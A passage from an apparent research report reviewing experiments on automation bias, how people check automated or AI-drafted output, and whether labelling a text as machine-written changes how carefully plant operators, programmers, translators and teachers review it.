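These studies left open whether people would have missed the same problems without automation. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report to NASA, using a simple flight simulation with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

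Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Overrating the aid didn't cause these errors, since on average the students guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. They knew it made mistakes but didn't check it accordingly.

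The aid still improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. Plant managers who measured only average performance would have judged it a success.

### The process-control experiments

Skitka's gauges were always visible, so the experiment couldn't show who had looked at them. A group in Berlin solved this by hiding each reading until a participant clicked on it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). The group trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Each click showed one tank level, flow or trend graph for ten seconds.

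The researchers had worked out which readings were needed to confirm each fault, usually two to four, so they could compare these with the readings each student checked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had introduced this measure in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, in which 21% accepted a wrong diagnosis, most of them without checking it properly.

In the 2012 experiment, 14 students worked by hand and 42 had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For some of the 42, the aid also listed the necessary actions, and for others it carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers warned all 42 that the aid could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours, followed by a wrong one.

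While the aid was right, the students checked it quite well. They opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, and this figure did not fall over the two hours. They opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings as time went on, which looks more like learning the job than neglecting it. They also checked less when checking was more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid carried out the repairs skipped those adjustments most often.

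When the wrong diagnosis came, 18 of the 42 accepted it. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

### Looking without noticing

People who follow a machine that is wrong may never have looked at the evidence against it, or they may have seen that evidence and trusted the machine more. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first "weak automation bias" and regard it as a kind of negligence. They call the second "strong automation bias" and regard it as giving up one's own judgment to the machine.

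Skitka's work pointed to the first explanation. In three written scenarios, 200 students read about a disagreement between a computer and a set of gauges, and learned how reliable each was. They showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people fail to look for contrary evidence, but do not discount it once they have it.

The Berlin results are hard to reconcile with that. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only 7 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong, but followed it anyway.

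Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it kept up the routine of checking but had stopped thinking about what they saw. People presumably slow down because they have noticed a mismatch, so the timing is good evidence that these students had not noticed one, though it doesn't explain why.

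In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the students who accepted it, some had not looked at every reading, some had looked but could not report what they had seen, and some could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway. The students who looked but could not report the readings fit neither of Jovchevski and colleagues' categories, because they consulted the evidence but were not aware of what it showed.

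A computer can record that a supervisor opened the permit register before approving a handover note, but not whether the supervisor compared the two or just glanced at the register out of habit. This is a problem for any plant that hopes to monitor reviewers through its software.

### What a good record is worth

Manzey and colleagues describe how a system's good record can lead people to check it less. Each correct output raises trust a little, so people check a little less. If nothing goes wrong, they take this as a sign that less checking was enough and cut back further. A visible failure has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

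Their second experiment tested this on 88 engineering students. Some saw 5 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one and others saw 20. In half the groups, the aid had also failed once at the start. The failures affected the students more than the run of correct diagnoses did. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report the same result in *Misuse of automation*, but probably from the same experiment, since the designs are so similar.

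People also rely somewhat less on generative AI when they see it make more errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool on a new diagram and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Whether the failures had come on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

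If the tool had succeeded as often on the new diagrams, the chance would have been worth 45 cents to people who had seen one failure and 25 cents to those who had seen five. People who had seen a good tool therefore undervalued it, and bids fell much less than the tool's performance did. However, participants had to write the instructions to the tool themselves, and some may have doubted their own ability more than the tool's.

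A run of correct outputs is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. Suppose a tool gets 2% of its statements about valve positions wrong. The chance that 20 in a row are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For a tool that gets 0.5% wrong, it is about 90%. An operator who has seen 20 correct statements can hardly tell the two tools apart. Even the worse tool would get 100 in a row right about 13% of the time.

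The calculation also assumes that somebody checked the statements. A supervisor who has signed forty drafts without opening the log knows only that none caused obvious trouble. Some may have contained errors that didn't matter that day.

Less checking does not necessarily make a plant worse off, though. Suppose 5% of the statements in handover notes are wrong and readers catch 80% of those errors, so 1% of all statements are wrong and get through. If better software cuts the error rate to 1% and readers check less and catch only 40%, then 0.6% get through. The plant is worse off only if checking declines faster than the drafts improve, or if the remaining errors are the dangerous ones.

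### Experience and failure training

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from complacency or automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both in experts as well as novices. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Stein, citing two later reviews of medical and other decision aids, says that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but still make both kinds of error. Jovchevski and colleagues note, however, that omission errors in the 1998 cockpit study were more common among the more experienced pilots.

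In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than they did alone, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The researchers say that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake. That may be true, but the study included too few licensed nurses to show much about experienced ones.

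In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's 2008 experiment, people who had seen a diagnostic aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. The more thorough checking did not prevent every error.

Experiencing an aid's failures also seems to improve checking only for the kind of failure experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar simulation. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others only heard that the aid might fail. The first group later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no better than the others and made just as many commission errors. Overall, 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

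If the same is true of documents, practising on drafts with wrong valve numbers would make reviewers better at checking valve numbers but do little to help them notice missing items. Practice drafts should therefore include every kind of error the plant expects its software to make. Nobody has shown that this works for text, but the process-control result suggests it would.

Telling people about the problem can help, but it helps less. In a second flight-simulation study, Skitka gave one group the usual training, told another that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and taught a third about omission and commission errors. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The difference between the first two groups could have been chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference, and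 none of the training reduced omission errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate", because participants in Skitka's best group still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

### Colleagues and approved procedures

Operators judge a colleague's notes by past notes too, but they usually know more about the colleague. If one supervisor always walks the unit before writing the handover note and another tends to copy yesterday's tank levels, an operator who knows this can check only the second supervisor's levels, and can ask either of them what they meant. Operators have a harder time learning a language model's habits. The same software may draft every shift's note, and it can describe forty pumps correctly and then misread an abbreviation that any trainee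 would know.

Knowing who wrote a note can also be dangerous, because a reader who trusts a careful colleague has little reason to look beyond the note, even though it may leave something out, as the handover at Piper Alpha did.

Operators can judge an approved procedure by its own track record as well as its author's. An operator who has started the same pump two hundred times has good reason to believe the steps work, and may no longer read them. Cattarin estimates that 29% of procedural failures involve people not following the procedure, which could include both deliberate shortcuts and mistakes made because people no longer read the steps.

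The Berlin students' behaviour suggests how people choose what to skip. They dropped readings they could do without, kept nearly all the essential ones, and cut corners most on the checks that took the most work. In a plant, the check that takes the most work is often a walk to the equipment to read a tag, which may be the only way to discover that the procedure names the wrong valve. Experienced operators could therefore do most of their checking more efficiently and still skip the checks that would catch such an error.

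Operators sometimes follow a step they suspect is wrong. The closest case here is the pilots who shut down an engine after saying they wouldn't, though they were responding to an alert rather than a written step. Plant operators also have an incentive to follow the step. Challenging it means stopping the job, finding a supervisor and perhaps waiting for a formal change, while following it takes no extra time, and somebody else has approved it. Some operators instead correct only their working copy, as at Fredericia.

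### A rule for choosing what to check

Since nobody can check everything, it helps to have a rule for where to spend the time. A simple one is to check a step when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (cost if missed) > cost of checking

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 70% of errors. The Berlin experiment suggests that 70% is not too low. At most 35 of the 42 students with an aid opened every reading they needed, and 11 of those still failed to notice that the diagnosis was wrong, so a complete check caught the error at most 69% of the time.

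| Chance of error | Loss if missed | Average loss prevented by the check | Worth a minute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 minutes | 1.68 minutes | Yes |
| 0.5% | 120 minutes | 0.42 minutes | No |
| 2% | 100,000 minutes | 1,400 minutes | Yes |
| 0.5% | 100,000 minutes | 350 minutes | Yes |

The 120-minute loss might be a wasted trip and a repeated sample. The 100,000-minute loss, about ten weeks, might result from serious damage to a compressor.

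Suppose that the 2% is a machine's error rate and the 0.5% a trusted colleague's. The minor step is then worth checking only if the machine wrote it, while the serious step is worth checking whoever wrote it. With these numbers, the author matters only when the loss from an error is between about 71 and 286 minutes. Smaller losses don't justify checking either author's step, and larger ones justify checking both.

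The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. One author might make four or five times as many errors as another, about the gap Hartman and colleagues found between machine-drafted and physician-written emergency notes. But the consequences of an error in a plant vary by a factor of hundreds or thousands, from a misspelt name to an open valve on a live line. The possible consequences of an error should therefore usually count for more than who wrote the text. A supervisor with ten minutes for a handover note should spend them on isolations, disabled safety systems and open permits, including those a trusted colleague described.

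For serious steps, the rule supports more than one check. If the error rate is 0.5% and a check catches 70% of errors, the chance of an error remaining after the first check is 0.15%. A second check of the same quality would still prevent an average loss of 105 minutes, provided the second reader works independently. A reader who assumes the first has done the work adds much less.

The rule has weaknesses. Operators have to guess most of the numbers, and no sensible plant would measure a possible death in lost minutes. The rule covers only the steps in the draft, so operators have to look separately for anything missing. It also undervalues checking a new tool's drafts, because it ignores what early checks teach operators about how often the tool is wrong.

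People respond to consequences, at least in hypothetical situations. In one of Skitka's scenarios, 61 students imagined themselves as a shift supervisor at a nuclear plant. In some cases only the computer indicated that the reactor core was overheating, and in others only the gauges did. The students tended to favor a shutdown whichever source indicated overheating, and more so when overheating could release radioactivity.

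Students sometimes followed the less reliable source, which can be good judgment, although Skitka calls it a bias toward action. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show normal readings. If the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand and the two sources fail independently, the chance that the core is overheating is still about 31%. That is high enough to justify cutting off some customers' electricity for a few hours. The case for shutdown weakens if overheating was much less likely to begin with, but even then operators shouldn't automatically follow the more reliable source.

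Real operators may be less consistent. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory in *Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025) and found that perceived risk had mixed effects. In some studies, higher stakes led people to spend longer verifying the automation and to answer more accurately. In others, higher stakes led people to rely on automation more than on human teammates, or to use automation less. Yamani and colleagues add that researchers had not yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models.

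### Does slow review have its own risks?

The experiments so far put people under some time pressure, but an engineer approving a procedure may have days. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, argues that slow review brings different dangers. For Stein, the question that matters is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" Stein's paper is about nuclear regulators who use AI to summarise and check safety documents, a task much closer to approving a procedure than to flying a simulated plane.

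Stein accepts that slow review has advantages, since reviewers have time to think, several people look at the same case, and they have to write down their reasons. But over months of good results, they may get used to accepting what the AI produces. They may let it read the long documents for them, lose the skills needed to notice its mistakes, and assume somebody else has checked. An aid that is right 95% of the time might do the most harm after people have learned that checking is usually a waste of effort.

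There is fairly good evidence that having enough time does not by itself protect people from wrong AI advice. Stein cites a randomised study of US clinicians who read written cases, without the usual pressures of a ward. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias even in people with only one task to do. On the clinicians' figures, average accuracy would fall only if the advice were misleading in at least a fifth of cases. But the harm occurs mainly in the cases where the AI is wrong, so its importance depends on how serious those cases are.

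The argument about habituation is much weaker. Stein supports it with two general reviews of automation research and acknowledges that direct evidence is limited, because regulators have barely begun to use these tools. The Berlin students kept making their essential checks through two hours of correct diagnoses, which is mildly reassuring but is little evidence of what would happen over two years. People would very likely check less after hundreds of good drafts, but it is unknown how much less, or whether they would stop making the checks that matter.

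Stein again relies on a general review when discussing lost skill, but the Berlin experiment included a small test of it. At the end, all the students had to work without the aid. Those who had been carrying out the repairs themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done the repairs for them did slightly worse than at the start. All the groups could still diagnose faults as well as before, including the students who had received a diagnosis every time. People seem to have lost practice in the task that the machine took over completely, but kept their skill at the task where they still had to check its work.

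The effect was weak and the experiment lasted two days, but it suggests that plant engineers who only review drafts, as in the Idaho pilot, may get worse at searching the records for a document that contradicts an evaluation. They may still remain good at judging an evaluation that is well supported.

Stein has more direct evidence that people may leave the checking to each other. In an earlier experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had not flagged. Skitka's second flight-simulation study compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the individuals.

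Both members of each pair watched the same screen, and the second also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Nuclear reviewers work one after another and often have different expertise, so their checks should overlap less. But a plant should not assume that a second signature halves the risk, especially if both people read the same machine draft and neither opens the records.

Stein's concerns apply most directly to procedures, which several reviewers check with time to spare. By contrast, a single supervisor approves handover notes in a few minutes at the end of a shift. That supervisor would also see a new draft every day for years, so they could face both the time pressure of a cockpit and the slow habituation that Stein describes.

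## Do people read a text differently when they believe a machine wrote it?

They do, but not in a consistent way. In the most thorough experiment found for this report, programmers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model, but did not scan it in more detail. Translators made fewer changes to machine translations when they knew a machine had produced them. None of these people were plant operators. Most could judge the text largely by reading it, whereas an operator usually has to compare a handover note with the log.

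### Separating the belief from the text

Machine-drafted text often reads differently from human text, so people may treat the two differently even when they aren't thinking about who wrote them. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of scientific papers. Some edited the published abstract, and others edited one that GPT-4o had written for the same paper. Editors who did not know the source changed an average of 310 characters in the human abstracts and 245 in the machine-written ones. They also rated the machine-written abstracts as easier to read, which may explain much of the difference.

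To measure the effect of the belief alone, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only its stated author. They show a passage to two groups of readers, with a different label for each group or no label for one, then swap the labels between groups for the next passage. This keeps the fast readers and the easy passages from all ending up under one label. Some of the labels usually have to be false, because a text has only one true author.

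An eye tracker can then record how people read. A fixation is a pause of about a fifth of a second or more when the eye rests on one spot, and people take in most of what they read during fixations. A saccade is the quick jump from one fixation to the next. Total fixation time on a passage measures how long someone looked at it. Saccade length is a rougher guide to how they read it, because short jumps often mean line-by-line reading and long ones skimming.

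Hazra and colleagues measured editing instead. Their character counts are edit distances, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original text into the edited one.

### Programmers reading labelled code

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, studied 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each person reviewed four files of about 77 lines and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers took the code from two open-source projects, using versions older than ChatGPT and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, so people had written all of it. They then added faults for the reviewers to find, such as a wrong variable or function call.

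Seven passages of code, between 2 and 25 lines long, carried a label for some participants and not for others. The label named a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files, and the researchers rotated which two. The researchers told participants that their imaginary employer required staff to label any code from the chatbot, so participants had good reason to assume that a person had written the unlabelled code.

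People looked at passages for longer when they were labelled as machine-written. They spent about 15 seconds on a six-line passage with nested conditions when it had no label, and about 20 seconds when it did. For the 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference to passages that were quick to read, and its effect seemed to depend more on complexity than on length. The estimates for single passages are uncertain because people read at very different speeds.

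The label did not change how people scanned the code. Their saccades (the eye's jumps between fixations) averaged between 85 and 110 pixels either way, and for most passages the difference was only 2 or 3 pixels. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly.

A game developer in the study gave one reason for the extra time. The developer would assume that a person who wrote strangely complex code had a reason for it, but the same code from an AI would just look odd. Plant procedures contain many odd steps, some of them added after incidents that few people remember. Reviewers may leave such a step alone, even if it is wrong, when they think a colleague wrote it, and are more likely to question it when they think a machine did. Questioning it would help if the machine invented the step but could do harm if the machine correctly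 copied it from the old procedure.

Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a specification, looking back and forth between it and the code to see whether they agreed. Seven used it as an explanation, typically reading it before the code, and two did both. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues that found a similar back-and-forth pattern when developers checked Copilot's code.

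The prompt also makes the experiment harder to interpret. Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and gave people something to compare it with, and the unlabelled version did neither. A highlighted passage with a colleague's name and a note of what the colleague had set out to write might have held people's attention just as long. The study is good evidence that this particular label changed how people read, but weaker evidence that their belief about the author caused the change.

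### Earlier experiments with repair tools

Two experiments from 2020 avoided this problem by giving the human and machine authors similar labels. The "machine" in both was an automated repair tool, a program that proposes fixes for faulty code. These tools came before today's language models, and reviewers probably expected different things from them than they would from a language model.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), ten students each reviewed six fixes to a program that draws charts. The researchers randomly attributed three fixes to a repair tool, jGenProg, and three to an invented programmer, David Gilbert. Students spent almost the same time on both, 348 seconds for the machine label and 350 for the human one. The label also made no significant difference to how many times their eyes paused on the text or to the length of the jumps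 between pauses.

Students spent more of their time on the code around the fix when it carried David Gilbert's name, and more on the tests when it carried the tool's name. Tests are short programs that check whether the code works. They offer independent evidence, but reading them would help only if the students also asked what the tests had missed, since repair tools often produced fixes that passed the available tests without curing the fault. The finding is shaky, because there were only ten students and the paper's main test statistic for the shift does not match the significance it reports.

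In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 students reviewed 60 small code changes while lying in a brain scanner. Before each change, they saw a picture of its supposed author, either a man, a woman or a computer, although people had written all 60. The students spent an average of 21.7 seconds on changes attributed to machines, the same as for men, and 20.8 seconds on those attributed to women. In the 24 usable eye recordings, the supposed author made no significant difference to overall measures of gaze.

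That is some evidence that people don't generally read machine work for longer, but the students had only 25 seconds for each change and were already using most of it. The changes also averaged under nine lines, including the surrounding code, and Khojah and colleagues found little effect on code that was quick to read. A label could still have a large effect on how people read a four-page procedure.

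### Translators and editors

Translators call checking a human translation "revision" and checking a machine translation "post-editing". Daems and Macken (2020) assigned professional translators one task or the other but misled some of them about the source, giving some revisers a machine translation and some post-editors a human one. According to *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality* (Li and Daems, 2025), the translators in the 2020 study made the most changes to machine translations they believed were human, and those changes improved quality the most.

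These professionals put more effort into the machine's text when they didn't know a machine had written it, which counts against the expectation that people are more careful when they know.

The translators may have inferred from the label what kind of job they had. Li and Daems cite research on a literary translation in which post-editors mostly corrected the machine's errors, while the revisers who followed them mostly changed style and clarity. A translator who thinks the job is post-editing may stop once the text is acceptable. If so, a plant engineer who receives "an AI draft to check" may likewise take on a narrower job than one who receives "a procedure to review", even if the two documents are identical.

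Li and Daems also ran their own study, with 16 Chinese students on a master's course in translation. They asked the students to guess who had translated each text, and the students guessed reasonably well. The quality of the students' revisions depended partly on their guesses. But they based those guesses on the texts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the belief from the effect of whatever prompted it. The study is more useful as a reminder that readers form a view of the author without any label, so leaving the label off a handover note won't stop the next shift from guessing. The doctors who rated summaries for Shemtob and colleagues also formed a view, and were usually right.

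Hazra and colleagues gave some of their editors true information about the source of each abstract. Editors had a reason to do the job well, because they could double their $15 fee if reviewers accepted their version. The average edit distances were:

| Who wrote the abstract | Editor had no source information | Editor knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 310 | 248 |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 211 |

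Each row compares editors who knew the source of a text with editors who didn't, for the same kind of text. Editors who knew that a person had written the abstract changed 62 fewer characters (20%) than those who didn't know. For abstracts written by GPT-4o, editors who knew the source changed 35 fewer characters (14%), a difference that could easily be chance.

Editors made fewer changes under both the human label and the machine label, and the difference between the two reductions is well within what chance would produce. Hazra and colleagues suggest that editors hold back from rewriting another person's work. That may be true, but these results don't show that the human label had a different effect from the machine label. Even the evidence for the larger reduction is weaker than it looks, because each editor worked on three abstracts and the statistical test treats these as edited by three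 different people. Editors may change a little less whenever they learn the source, whatever it is.

### What reviewers say they do

Twenty of the 32 participants in Khojah and colleagues' study said they judged labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. One engineer with 12 years' experience had decided early on that "it's all code" and needed equally careful review. Members of this group still tended to look briefly again at the labelled passages or the prompts, which they described as a quick instinctive check. These accounts are compatible, because a person can apply the same standards to two passages and spend longer on one of them. The stronger mismatch is that many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their saccades were no shorter.

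The other 12 said they looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Gaze patterns did not reliably distinguish people who had changed their criteria from people who hadn't, so eye tracking may miss one of the more important effects of a label. For example, two supervisors could spend the same time looking at a line about an isolation valve while one checks its clarity and the other its accuracy.

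The students in Huang and colleagues' study were also inconsistent about machines. Only 4 of the 37 said they would consider whether a person or a machine had written a change. But when the researchers asked them to compare the two, they made 23 comments that the machine's work was worse and only 8 that it was better, although people had written all of the changes. In practice, they accepted changes attributed to machines about as often as those attributed to men (78.0% and 79.7%). They accepted 84.4% of changes attributed to women, which accounts for most of the paper's finding that reviewers were less willing to accept machine code than human code.

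Labels that have nothing to do with machines can also change how people read. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed fixes to the same charting program, with labels giving each fix a high or low priority and a senior or junior author. Reviews took an average of 449 seconds for high-priority fixes and 406 for low-priority ones, and total fixation time was 271 seconds compared with 236. The author's seniority made no significant difference to either measure. *Exploring Social Signals in Code Review* (2024) appears to describe the same experiment, so it would be a mistake to count them as two. A sentence on methods and a figure caption in *An Eye for Trust* mention a different experiment in which developers had help from either a colleague or Copilot, but the paper does not otherwise report it.

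When Yabesi and colleagues asked students whether urgency had affected their decision to accept or reject a fix, 68% said that it hadn't. Acceptance rates were similar, at 56% for high priority and 50% for low, so the students may have been right about their decisions without knowing that they had taken longer to reach them. The paper's claim that participants failed to recognise how much the labels influenced them therefore goes a bit too far.

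Reviewers' accounts are still useful to a plant because they can show what people were looking for. The cockpit studies, in which some pilots did what they had said they wouldn't do, suggest that such accounts are less reliable about how long or how closely people looked.

### Why longer looking need not mean better checking

Extra time may help in some cases. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which reviewers who looked at faulty code for longer tended to find more faults. But spotting a fault could also make people look longer, as seems to have happened with the Berlin students who caught the wrong diagnosis.

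A long fixation can also mean that the text is hard to understand, or just interesting. Short saccades are ambiguous too. Khojah and colleagues take them as a sign of careful reading, but Bertram and colleagues expected them from people who distrusted the author and were searching inefficiently. If the label had shortened saccades in either experiment, the two teams might have interpreted the result in opposite ways.

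Neither measure shows whether the reader found the errors. Khojah and colleagues put faults in the code but did not measure how many of them people found, so their study cannot show whether the extra 15 seconds helped. Yabesi and colleagues did score accuracy, and found that students judged 70% of high-priority fixes and 63% of low-priority ones correctly. That difference could be chance but is also compatible with a real improvement.

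The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how carefully someone checked a draft. In the invented handover note about pumps A and B, the draft gives an isolation valve as 131 when it should be 113. Correcting it has an edit distance of 2. A supervisor who rewrites the opening sentence to sound more natural could easily reach an edit distance of 60 and leave the wrong valve number in place. Another who compares every line with the log and finds nothing wrong will have an edit distance of zero, the same as someone who approves the note without reading it.

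When time is short, readers who spend longer on one passage have less time for another. Suppose a supervisor has ten minutes to check a note, half of it labelled as machine-drafted, and spends 60% longer on each labelled line than on each other line. The labelled half then gets about 6.2 minutes, leaving 3.8 for the rest instead of 5. This helps if the labelled half contains most of the serious errors, but if a tired colleague typed the isolations by hand, the supervisor is more likely to miss a mistake in them.

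Where people look probably matters more than how long they look. Someone could study "valve 131" for a full minute without learning that it is wrong, because the evidence is in the log. For plant documents, how often a reader looks from the draft to the record it is based on would be a better measure than total viewing time. Some of the programmers looked back and forth between the code and the prompt in a similar way.

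Even this measure might not distinguish between two ways of checking the note, because the eye tracker might record much the same number of glances for each. A supervisor who looks up each sentence of the note in the log should find the wrong valve, but could easily miss the worsening smell at pump B's seal, because the note doesn't mention it. A supervisor who looks for each line of the log in the note should find both.

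## Does labelling the source help reviewers catch errors?

Nobody has shown that labelling the source helps reviewers catch errors. Only a few experiments have measured how well people catch errors in identical material under different source labels, and their results conflict. Greek teachers corrected a wrong mark less fully when they believed an AI had given it. Americans judging short arguments let more bad reasoning pass when they believed a person had written it. Among physicians reading chest X-rays, wrong advice was about equally misleading under either label.

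### Catching more errors or flagging more of everything

If reviewers catch more errors after a plant starts labelling its machine-drafted procedures, they may have become better at telling wrong passages from right ones, which psychologists call sensitivity. Or they may be flagging more passages of every kind, including correct ones, because their criterion has changed, meaning they need less doubt before they flag something. To tell which has happened, the plant would have to count false flags (correct passages that reviewers query) as well as errors caught.

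The standard model assumes that each passage raises some level of doubt in the reader, that wrong passages raise more doubt on average, and that the reader flags everything above a threshold. If H is the share of wrong passages that the reader flags, and F is the share of right passages that the reader flags by mistake, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reader who flags at random has a sensitivity of 0. A higher criterion means the reader is more reluctant to flag.

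| | Errors caught | False flags | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Label that makes reviewers flag more | 75% | 22% | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Label that helps them tell wrong from right | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |

Both labels in the table raise the share of errors caught from 60% to 75%. But the label that makes reviewers flag more also slightly lowers their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell errors from correct text. Almost all of the change is in their criterion, which is how readily they flag something as an error.

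The number of extra false flags for each extra error caught depends on how many errors there are to find. If 20 of 1,000 statements are wrong, reviewers without a label catch 12 errors and raise 98 false flags. With the label that makes them flag more, they catch 15 errors and raise about 216 false flags, which is about 39 extra false flags for each extra error caught. That could still be worthwhile. If checking a false flag against a drawing takes a minute, 39 minutes is a short time to spend finding a wrong isolation valve. But the plant could probably get the same result by asking reviewers to query anything they feel unsure about, whoever wrote it.

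Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, used these formulas to test labels on social media. They showed 24 news posts, each with a claim and a picture, to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half the claims were false, and AI had generated half the pictures. When the AI-generated pictures carried an "AI-Generated" label, people rejected more of the false claims beside them but also believed fewer of the true ones. Their overall sensitivity was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, so the labels made them slightly worse at telling true claims from false.

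A label can raise reviewers' sensitivity only if it gives them information that distinguishes errors from correct entries, or prompts them to look for it. In the invented handover note about pumps A and B, a "machine-drafted" label at the top would cast equal doubt on valve 112, which is correct, and valve 131, which is wrong. The label would help only if it prompted the supervisor to open the log.

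### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

The experiment closest to a professional checking someone else's work comes from Greece. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 schoolteachers with about 20 years' experience on average. Each saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

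The mark of 5 was always 3 points out. For some teachers, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Mark given | Average error left, colleague label | Average error left, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
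|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left 22% more of the error in place under the AI label. That figure is adjusted for age, education, subject and how generously each teacher had marked an earlier exercise. Without these adjustments, the difference is about 14%.

The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases in a combined analysis. Teachers also corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, whoever had given them, perhaps because they were reluctant to take marks away from a student.

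The teachers rated the AI below the human colleague for ability, fairness and responsibility, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade their students' work. Even so, when a grade was too harsh, they corrected less of the error if it came from the AI than if it came from the colleague.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader look competent, and they attribute 73% of the AI label's effect to perceived ability. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings. If teachers rated the AI as less able and this led to larger errors, then those who thought less of the grader must have corrected it less. Deferring to a machine because it seems able would produce the opposite pattern. The teachers also gave their ratings after choosing their mark, so they may partly have been justifying that choice.

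The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, those in the humanities and those confident with technology. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those in science and mathematics and those less confident with technology. Years of teaching made no significant difference. Some estimates for contrasting groups overlap, and the researchers advise caution in comparing them. Still, a plant would be unwise to assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

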